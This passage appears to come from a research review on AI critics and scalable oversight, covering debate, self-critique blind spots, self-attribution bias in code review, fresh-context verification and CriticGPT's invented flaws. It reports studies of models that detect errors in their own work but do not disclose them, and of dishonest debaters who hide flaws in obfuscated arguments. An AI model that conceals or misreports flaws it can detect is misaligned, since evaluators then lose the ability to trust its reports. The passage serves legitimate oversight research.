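*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe detected corrupted material in a model's context almost perfectly, but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. When asked for its confidence, the model gave replies that did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The model had encoded the corruption, but this affected neither its answers nor its stated confidence.

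*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a related signal in models' step-by-step reasoning. A probe using only the activations at the first step ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 79 percent of the time in one model and 69 percent in a second. The paper defines a "concealment gap" as the probe's score minus that of a classifier given only the text of that step. But the text classifier mostly counts words, so a careful human reader might notice problems that it misses. Part of the probe's signal could also come from the difficulty of the problem, which Saunders and colleagues controlled for by comparing answers to the same question.

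### Verdicts on facts in newer models

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared how well models produce facts with how well they verify them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the training data. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

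Davidson and colleagues then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about a game, and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim independently, the possible outcomes are:

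| Verdict | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

This result qualifies the argument that confirming a date takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A model that can't reliably date the opening of the Suez Canal might still reject 1867. The result also shows how a gap could arise between a model's verdicts on factual claims and its critiques of them. GPT 5.4 rejected most of the wrong scores but could supply the right score for only about half of the games. Even a critique as brief as "this score looks wrong" would help an evaluator who can look up the score.

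The researchers supplied the wrong scores, though, and a model is probably less likely to reject an error it would make itself. Asking the models to reason longer did not meaningfully improve their overall accuracy, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

The models also judged changing facts poorly. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models on a new version of an invented fact, the models produced the new version but accepted both the old and new versions. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. A critic with this weakness could accept a statement that is no longer true.

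### Rewarding a copy for finding flaws

If a model can point out a flaw but usually doesn't, a developer can try changing the reward for doing so. A model trained on evaluators' approval loses reward when it points out an error in its own work that the evaluator would have missed, so the developer can instead reward a copy of the model for exposing errors.

This is the incentive argument behind debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. In their example, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday:

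1. Alice recommends Alaska.
2. Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer.
3. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali.
4. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Alice had no reason to mention passports until Bob's suggestion threatened to beat hers. Because she raised the problem, the judge only had to assess it, not think of it. The other side gains by refuting a bad objection, as Bob's reply shows, and this is meant to stop a critic from winning with one.

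The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the setting. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. When the program could see six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The experiment shows that competition can reveal useful evidence, but it involved no written arguments.

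Even if debate leads to correct verdicts, the debaters can choose which true claims to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that debaters could use this freedom to pursue another aim.

The incentive argument favours a critic with a different reward, and a developer can give that reward to the author model as well. Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing model, asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding the author for an accurate assessment. With all outputs in the required format, the reward was

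$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), $s'$ is the author's own score, and $m$ is the quality of the author's written assessment. The table assumes that $m$ is 1 when the author's score is accurate.

| Proof | Author's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real errors listed | 0.24 |
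| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The model therefore receives some reward for admitting a flaw but none for hiding it. After this training, proofs selected using the model's own scores were significantly better than average, according to the verifier. On competition problems that it could not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

Of the newer work, this comes closest to comparing what a self-critic reports with what a trained critic reports. But Shao and colleagues give no figures for how lenient the author model was before the change, and no evaluator used the assessments. In their final procedure, each round's author model starts from the verifier's weights. If the lenient author model also started that way, it probably had much of the ability needed to judge proofs but did not apply it to its own.

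None of these newer studies repeats the full generator–discriminator–critique measurement, and none measures the CD gap for a self-critic and a trained critic on the same answers. Critics trained with reinforcement learning get better results, but this doesn't establish whether they report more of the flaws they can detect, because the training can also improve detection. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, for example, the trained critic's verdicts also became more accurate.

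### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether criticism from a copy of the model that wrote an answer helps weaker models judge whether the answer is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so a program could check every verdict.

In the baseline, called consultancy, the author model solved the problem and then argued for its solution. Debate added a second copy of the same model, which read the solution and said whether it agreed and why, so it never had to attack an answer it judged correct. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself checked the answer instead of summarising what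 it had been told.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
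| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, where the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and they rejected about as many right answers as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model was only 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more dependable estimate. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because on the programming problems a second author arguing for its own solution did not produce the same improvement.

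In all five pairings, the author model was better at verifying answers than at solving the problems, with solving rates between 60 and 74 percent and verification accuracy between 76 and 91 percent. The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones predicted where debate would help, but the gap between solving and verifying did not. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right from wrong answers, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critique to read.

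This suggests that a critic helps a human evaluator only if it detects flaws the evaluator would miss and the evaluator checks what it reports. The ability to detect flaws in its own model's work isn't enough. The researchers could not fully separate these conditions from general ability, because there were only five pairings and the ones that gained were also the most capable.

The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all of the benefit. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to show people a single critique. But Elasky and colleagues prompted their critics without training them to win, so rebuttals may matter more against a critic that has learned to persuade the judge.

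The study therefore supports asking a copy of the author model to assess the output independently instead of defending it. It doesn't test whether rewarding that copy makes it report more of the flaws it detects.

### Flaws that no critic can locate

Rewards can't help when a critic can tell that an argument is flawed but can't locate the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

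They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with two statements:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, so at least one of the statements must be false. But anyone who could always identify the false statement could also find the number's factors, which is extremely hard. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

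Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more concerned that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The method is to break a claim into many plausible smaller claims, only a few of which are wrong, so checking any one will almost always show it to be true. Elasky and colleagues point to a later theoretical design, prover–estimator debate, that is meant to reduce this risk.

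In such a case, the CD gap would be large no matter how willing the critic was to report flaws. A trained critic would do no better than a self-critic unless training taught it to locate the error, and an outside critic would help only if it could find an error that the author model could not.

A developer could still show the evaluator the model's flaw score when no convincing critique is available. The score might help the evaluator decide which answers need more time or a specialist. But the evaluator could not check the score as they would a critique, or tell whether it reflected a real error or just a writing style that contractors had often criticised.

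## Whether seeing an answer as its own makes a model lenient

Developers often ask for a self-critique in the same conversation as the answer, because it takes only one more message. The answer is then in the model's own earlier turn, and the model may report fewer flaws there than in the same text from someone else. The evidence suggests that pasting the answer into a new session removes some of this leniency but does little about errors that come from missing knowledge. Letting the model look things up probably helps more with those errors. All of this evidence concerns corrections, ratings or lists of flaws that programs and models scored, so it doesn't show whether the critiques help people judge better.

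### Early doubts about self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. On common-sense questions, one round of review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

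Earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent with the key, but fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds without it.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the wording of the request caused some of the drop in scores. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score on the mathematics problems fell by only half a point. The experiment also never presented a model's answer to it as someone else's, so it can't show whether the models were unable to find their errors or only missed them when the answers were presented as their own.

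### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in a user's message, to which it replied. In one example, the error was answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 makes. The model stopped without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn, but explained that the answer is 2 when it was in the user's message. A model that behaves this way must have had the knowledge to correct the error in both cases.

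Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means that accuracy is the same wherever the error appears, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. If a model can't correct the errors in either place, Tsui sets the value to 0.

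The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted, and 448 harder problems with errors that a language model made when answering them. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. The table gives some individual results.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
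|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 65.2% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | School mathematics | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |

The last model was trained on long reasoning examples. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot, and some, including this one, did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

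### Why one word made such a difference

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the non-reasoning models by 89.3 percent on average. On school mathematics, their average accuracy rose from 18 to 80 percent, close to the 88 percent they reached when the error was in the user's message.

This suggests that much of the blind spot comes from the model failing to start checking, rather than from judging its own work favourably. The model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, nobody has asked it to check anything and it can stop. A developer who requests a self-critique has already asked the model to check, so the 64.5 percent is not an estimate of how many flaws a self-critique would miss. Tsui also warns that the figure depends on the design of the test. The speaker and the position of the error change together,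 so Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role and not to authorship.

Every problem in the test also contained an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as the review requests did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary conversation datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no possible correction markers, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Almost none of those examples involved mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than any new mathematics.

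Another experiment showed that conversational role matters even when the text stays the same. Tsui recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations at the end of each error and calculated the average difference between errors in the model's own turn and errors in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9 to as much as 31 percent. This was still less than half its accuracy when the error was in the user's message, but a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so at least two separate mechanisms seem to be involved.

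### Mistakes the models really made

The blind spot largely concerns errors that a model can correct when they appear in a user's message, and many of a model's own mistakes may not be of this kind. Tsui collected errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected, then presented each model's errors to it in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. For factual errors, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3 percent (about 4 of 76) and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8 percent (about 14 of 130).

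Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may have been luck, since a model that answers a question again will sometimes get it right, and the experiment had no comparison to show how often this happened. About nine in ten of the errors remained uncorrected after the change of position. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested did about as badly when they answered their missed questions again. Larger models might correct more of their own mistakes.

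### Ratings of a model's own code

A direct request for an evaluation doesn't remove the effect of position. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined whether each patch worked. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the baseline, the patch appears in a user's message in a new session.
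- In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- In the later-turn arrangement, the patch stands in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

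| Where the patch stands | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new session | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| The model's earlier turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

The ratings got worse mainly because the models gave higher marks to failing patches, where a warning would have been most useful. Marks for passing patches rose less.

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on how risky the model rated it. The researchers asked models to rate patches with security weaknesses, and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings in these three cases typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The models gave much lower risk ratings when the patch appeared in their own earlier turn. A developer therefore can't expect to remove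 the bias by adding "another model wrote this" to the request, but can reduce it by moving the patch out of the model's earlier turn.

Khullar and colleagues also explain why developers could easily miss the problem. Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, most of them written by other models or people. When the researchers put another model's patches in the reviewer's earlier turn, the AUROC was 0.99, the same as in the baseline. The bias appeared mainly when a model had written the patch it was rating. A developer who relied on the fixed set would think the follow-up question worked as well as a new session, and might set the threshold for sending a patch to a person too low. The follow-up question is also tempting because it takes less computation, since the system can reuse its earlier work on the conversation.

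This differs from Tsui's finding, where errors written by others had a large effect when they were placed in the model's turn. The task may explain the difference. Tsui's models weren't asked to check for errors, so they could overlook anyone's. The models rating patches had to give a judgement, and their leniency seems to have depended on something they recognised in their own work. Reasoning removed most of the blind spot Tsui found, but it doesn't seem to remove this leniency. When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about risky code, its bias didn't consistently shrink.

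The code-correctness figures need some caution. The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about which model did the rating, so the rater may have differed between a model's own patches and other patches. The baseline of 0.99 is also unusually good, since it would mean that the author model, reading its own patch afresh, could separate good from bad almost perfectly. By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that models interpreting medical images remained more lenient towards their own errors even in fresh contexts with authorship hidden. A new session may work well for code because the reviewer can check the patch against the problem description and the surrounding files, whereas a model that has misread an image will often misread it again.

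### A second look in a new session

The benefit of a new session is less certain for lists of flaws, which are closer to the critiques an evaluator would read. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the errors that Song had planted, it did robustly better in a new session than in a second review in the original session. Its F1 was also higher than in a single review in the original session (28.6 percent to 27.1), but that difference could easily be chance.

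Song had also claimed that lead in the first version of the study, based on the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2 percent and the ordinary self-review 25.7 percent. In the second run, the self-review led by 28.6 percent to 25.0. In the records of the third run, Song found that 92 percent of the self-review's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could no longer confirm that they were the model's unedited output and excluded the run. The new session's lead over a single self-review was not significant without that run ($p$ = 0.26), but would have been with it ($p$ = 0.043).

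A language difference complicates even the more robust result. The documents and the original session's reviews were in Korean, but the new sessions' reviews were in English. This may have helped the new sessions if the model reasons better in English, but it may also have hurt them because the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

The errors were also planted, and the work of Khullar and colleagues suggests that this could hide part of the bias. If models are most lenient towards what they actually wrote, an ordinary self-review might do worse on natural mistakes than it did here. The study therefore leaves open whether a first review benefits from a new session. It gives a stronger reason to avoid a second review in the original session, where the model reported about as many problems as in its first review but caught fewer of the planted errors.

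Telling the new session what the user had originally asked for didn't help. Reviews with that information scored 23.8 percent, lower than reviews from a new session without it, though the difference could be chance ($p$ = 0.057).

### Questions that hide the draft

A new session still shows the reviewer the sentence it has to check, and this may lead it to agree. In 2023, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model turn its draft into questions and answer them without seeing the draft. The method has four steps:

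1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

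The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, now a very old model. When asked for people in a certain profession from a certain city, only about 17 percent of the names it gave were correct. When asked about those people individually, it answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly. Part of this difference comes from the task, because it is easier to say where someone was born than to think of people born in a given place. Even so, the result shows that a model can state something false while having the knowledge to correct it.

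On short biographies, an automatic fact-checker rated 55.9 percent of the statements in the original drafts as supported. The figure rose to 60.8 percent when the model wrote and answered questions about the draft in one prompt, with the draft in view. Hiding the draft added about 3 points, bringing it to 63.7 percent, and explicitly comparing each answer with the draft added almost 8 more, bringing it to 71.4 percent. Some of the improvement came from removing doubtful statements, since the average biography shrank from 16.6 statements to 12.3.

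Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. For the canal history, "When did the Suez Canal open?" is therefore a better check than "Did the Suez Canal open in 1867?"

Llama answered every question from memory, and Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method. If a model has learned the wrong date, it will give that date again, and the comparison will appear to confirm the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where the necessary facts are detailed and often change.

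### The same model with access to sources

New evidence can correct what a model remembers wrongly. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much such evidence helps when the weights stay the same. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each office task, such as writing a legal memo or completing a financial spreadsheet, ten times. Each model then checked its own attempts. It could read the source files, recalculate figures and run code, but had no answer key.

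One session looks for claims that differ between the attempts and checks them against the files. A second looks for claims that all the attempts share and tries to disprove them. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

Suppose the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts answer $100 million, citing a draft report, and a third answers $120 million, citing the final report. The first session checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. All three attempts agree on the currency, but the second session checks it and finds that the source uses euros. The corrected answer is €120 million, which none of the attempts gave.

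The table gives average scores across five collections of tasks. Every method except the first had the same ten attempts to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no check | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads all ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of the methods that only read the attempts | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Model picks one, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
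| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The same weights can therefore improve on a single attempt by more than six points, but the models needed direction about what to check as well as access to the files. With tools and only a general instruction to judge the attempts, they gained about half as much as VeriHarness did when it was also limited to picking an attempt. They did about as well as methods that compared attempts in pairs, which were the best of those that only read the attempts.

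Much of that direction came from a library of short written instructions, which Zhang and colleagues call skills. One skill is to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label. Removing the library lowered the full method's score by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude, while merging the first two checking sessions into one lowered it by only 0.8 points with either model. This suggests that dividing the checking between sessions mattered less than telling the model what to look for. The comparison doesn't show how much reviewing in the original conversation would lower the score, because both sessions were already separate from the attempts.

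A fresh context can't be relied on to remove errors that a model makes repeatedly. Claude made ten attempts at a collection of banking, law and consulting tasks, each in a separate run. All ten often gave the same value, and 34 percent of these agreed values were wrong. An eleventh attempt would probably have repeated many of those errors.

The session that challenged shared claims caught some of the shared errors, and it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. But in about 70 percent of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error lay in a later step. It tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped. A reviewing model can therefore share the answering model's habits about where to look, even when it has the evidence.

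Programs and model judges scored these results, and nobody tested whether a human evaluator would benefit. But the method produces a record that links each disputed claim to the check and the evidence behind it, which an evaluator could follow.

### The wrong citation

The canal history gives roughly 40 percent as the reduction in the voyage from London to Bombay, but the page it cites covers only the canal company's finances. The model that wrote the history may overlook this citation when reviewing it in the same conversation, because it is lenient towards its own work. In a new session, it might notice that the page's title doesn't fit the claim, but if the title is vague, it has no more evidence than it had before. Song reports a similar case from writing the *Cross-Context Review* paper. A review in a new session found 15 errors in the draft but didn't question whether the authors named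 in the references were real. A later session, told to concentrate on the references, found made-up or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. This is only one case, but it suggests that a fresh reviewer needs to be told to doubt the citations.

Chain-of-Verification could even make the citation look sound. From the sentence about the voyage, the model might generate the question "By how much did the canal shorten the voyage from London to Bombay?" Its answer, roughly 40 percent, would match the sentence. The question tests only the figure, so it misses the flaw in the link between the figure and its source. A better question would be whether the cited page gives the length of the voyage, but a model can't check this without opening the page.

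A reviewer with access to the cited page can search it for distances, find none and tell the evaluator, who can confirm this in a minute or two. The author model can itself be the reviewer, because it already knows enough to read a page about finances. But access alone may not be enough here either. The reviewer might look up the two distances, confirm that the voyage became about 40 percent shorter, and stop there, repeating the mistake of checking a correct intermediate result. Instructing the reviewer to open every cited page and find the passage that supports the sentence would make this less likely.

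The original conversation may also contain useful evidence, such as a record of which pages the author model opened, which could show that the model never read the page it cited. A new session would not have this record, but a developer could supply it without the rest of the conversation.

### What independence requires a second model

A developer can easily give the same model a fresh context by putting the answer in a user's message in a new session. This should reduce the leniency that comes from the answer's position in the conversation, and it may be nearly enough for work such as code, where the reviewer has the material needed for the check. If the model can open sources and recalculate figures, it can also supply independent evidence, which matters more for catching the wrong citation than who the reviewer is.

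It is harder for the model that wrote an answer to judge independently what to doubt in it. Zhang and colleagues partly overcame this with written instructions. In a further experiment, Claude started with no instructions and wrote its own after studying its failures on practice tasks. Claude's instructions worked better on new tasks than the ones people had written, but it had needed an outside grader to show it where it had failed.

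Starting a new session doesn't give a model knowledge that its weights lack. The case for an outside critic is therefore strongest when no source is available, or when nobody has told the model that wrote the answer which of its claims to check.

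## How often critics invent flaws, and what that costs

Telling a reviewing model what to doubt helps it find flaws but can also make it report flaws that don't exist. Evaluators have to spend time disproving each invented flaw, and if they believe one, they will mark down a sound answer. Models have invented flaws much more often than human reviewers have, and false reports become a larger share of all reports as the models writing the answers improve. Developers can remove many false reports by checking each report before anyone reads it, often without a second model. No published study seems to have measured whether self-critics or separate critics invent more flaws in critiques written for people.

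### Why a request for flaws produces some

A request such as "What is wrong with this answer?" implies that something is wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested how much the wording matters. They took more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. The first prompt asked only for yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked the model to explain any failure and fix the program. The table gives the share of correct programs that three of the models rejected on HumanEval, a set of short tasks.

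| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the models had not argued themselves into a rejection. Expecting to write a fix seems to have been enough to cause it. The longest prompt also made all three models accept fewer buggy programs, but there was little room for improvement, since GPT-4o had accepted only 2.4 percent of them when asked only for a verdict. These are verifier results from models that are no longer the strongest, and newer models may be less sensitive to the wording.

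In 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, the models mostly invented faults. In almost half, they claimed broadly that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14 percent, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Longer critiques bring more false reports for a different reason. A critic that lists its most confident doubts first will catch more flaws if it continues down the list, but each further comment is less likely to be right. The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use for the expected value of a comment, $pS - V - (1-p)F$, implies a stopping point. The value is positive only if the probability $p$ that the comment is right satisfies

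$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose that a wrong comment does harm equal to losing 5 minutes of the reader's time, in addition to the time spent checking it. A comment on the canal's opening date that takes 1 minute to check and would prevent 60 minutes' worth of harm if right is worth showing if it has at least a 9 percent chance of being right. A comment on code that takes an hour to check and would prevent 100 minutes' worth of harm needs at least a 62 percent chance of being right. Because these thresholds differ so much, no single limit on the number of comments suits both kinds.

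Training can also reward critics for inventing flaws, because a critic trained on human ratings gains whenever a rater believes a false complaint. Such complaints are hard to recognise. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much less about whether a critique contained a made-up problem than about whether it had caught the planted bug. Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced engineers to evaluate their reviewer, and even they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Any measured rate of hallucinated flaws therefore has some error.

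### CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues had contractors mark whether each critique contained a nitpick and whether it contained a fake problem. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both produced far more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human reviewers did. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer than ChatGPT, but the researchers describe its rate as still "quite high". The ranking was the same for planted and natural bugs.

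Part of the gap between models and people arises because the contractors judged whole critiques, and human reviewers made fewer comments in each. If each comment has a 15 percent chance of describing a fake problem, independently of the others, a critique with one comment contains a fake problem 15 percent of the time. A critique with four comments contains at least one $1 - 0.85^4$, or 48 percent, of the time. But the human reviewers, who commented less, also missed far more bugs.

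One published critique mixed a correct comment with poor ones. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass. It then criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing, and claimed that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated these other issues. An evaluator who checked the last two comments first might have stopped trusting the critique before reading about the real security flaw.

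The models that hallucinated more bugs were also more likely to catch the real ones. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among seven models that answer questions about images. Each of its 639 questions had a sound version and a version with a planted error. Models that noticed more of the errors could also raise more false alarms, while conservative models had higher precision. A developer who compares critics only by the number of flaws they catch may therefore choose one that mainly reports more flaws, whether or not they are real.

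### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI's researchers used a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off without retraining the critic. CriticGPT writes a critique as a series of quotations from the answer, called highlights, each followed by a comment. The search builds critiques one highlight at a time:

1. It starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The model writes four continuations.
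2. The reward model scores the four critiques. The search keeps the best two.
3. It removes the end of each, opens another quotation, and has the model write four continuations of each.
4. It keeps the best two of these eight and repeats the process, for four rounds in total.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, which makes 28. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

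$$\text{rm\_score} + \text{LENGTH\_MODIFIER} \times \text{num\_highlights}$$

The first term is the reward model's score, and the last is the number of quoted passages. The length modifier sets how much the score can drop in exchange for an additional comment. In this example with invented scores, a larger modifier selects a longer critique.

| Critique | Highlights | Reward model's score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
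|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The search returns A with a modifier of 0, B with 0.2 and C with 0.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, whose critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. On natural bugs, the longer critiques were less likely to omit a severe problem but more likely to include a false or trivial one. The version they called CriticGPT in their main comparisons used the third setting, which averaged four highlights.

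The researchers didn't know which point on the curve would produce the best training data. It was too expensive to collect a separate set of human judgements at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, so their choice of four comments per critique is a reasonable guess.

The search also worked less well when the researchers applied it to ChatGPT instead of the trained critic. With the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Choosing among critiques can't help much if all of them contain invented problems. Another drawback is that the search can't return an empty critique, even for a sound answer, because every candidate begins with a forced quotation.

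### When most answers are sound

How much an evaluator can trust a critic's report depends on what share of the answers are flawed. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of flawed answers (its recall) and 20 percent of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). The table applies these rates to 100 answers.

| Flawed answers | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
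| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |

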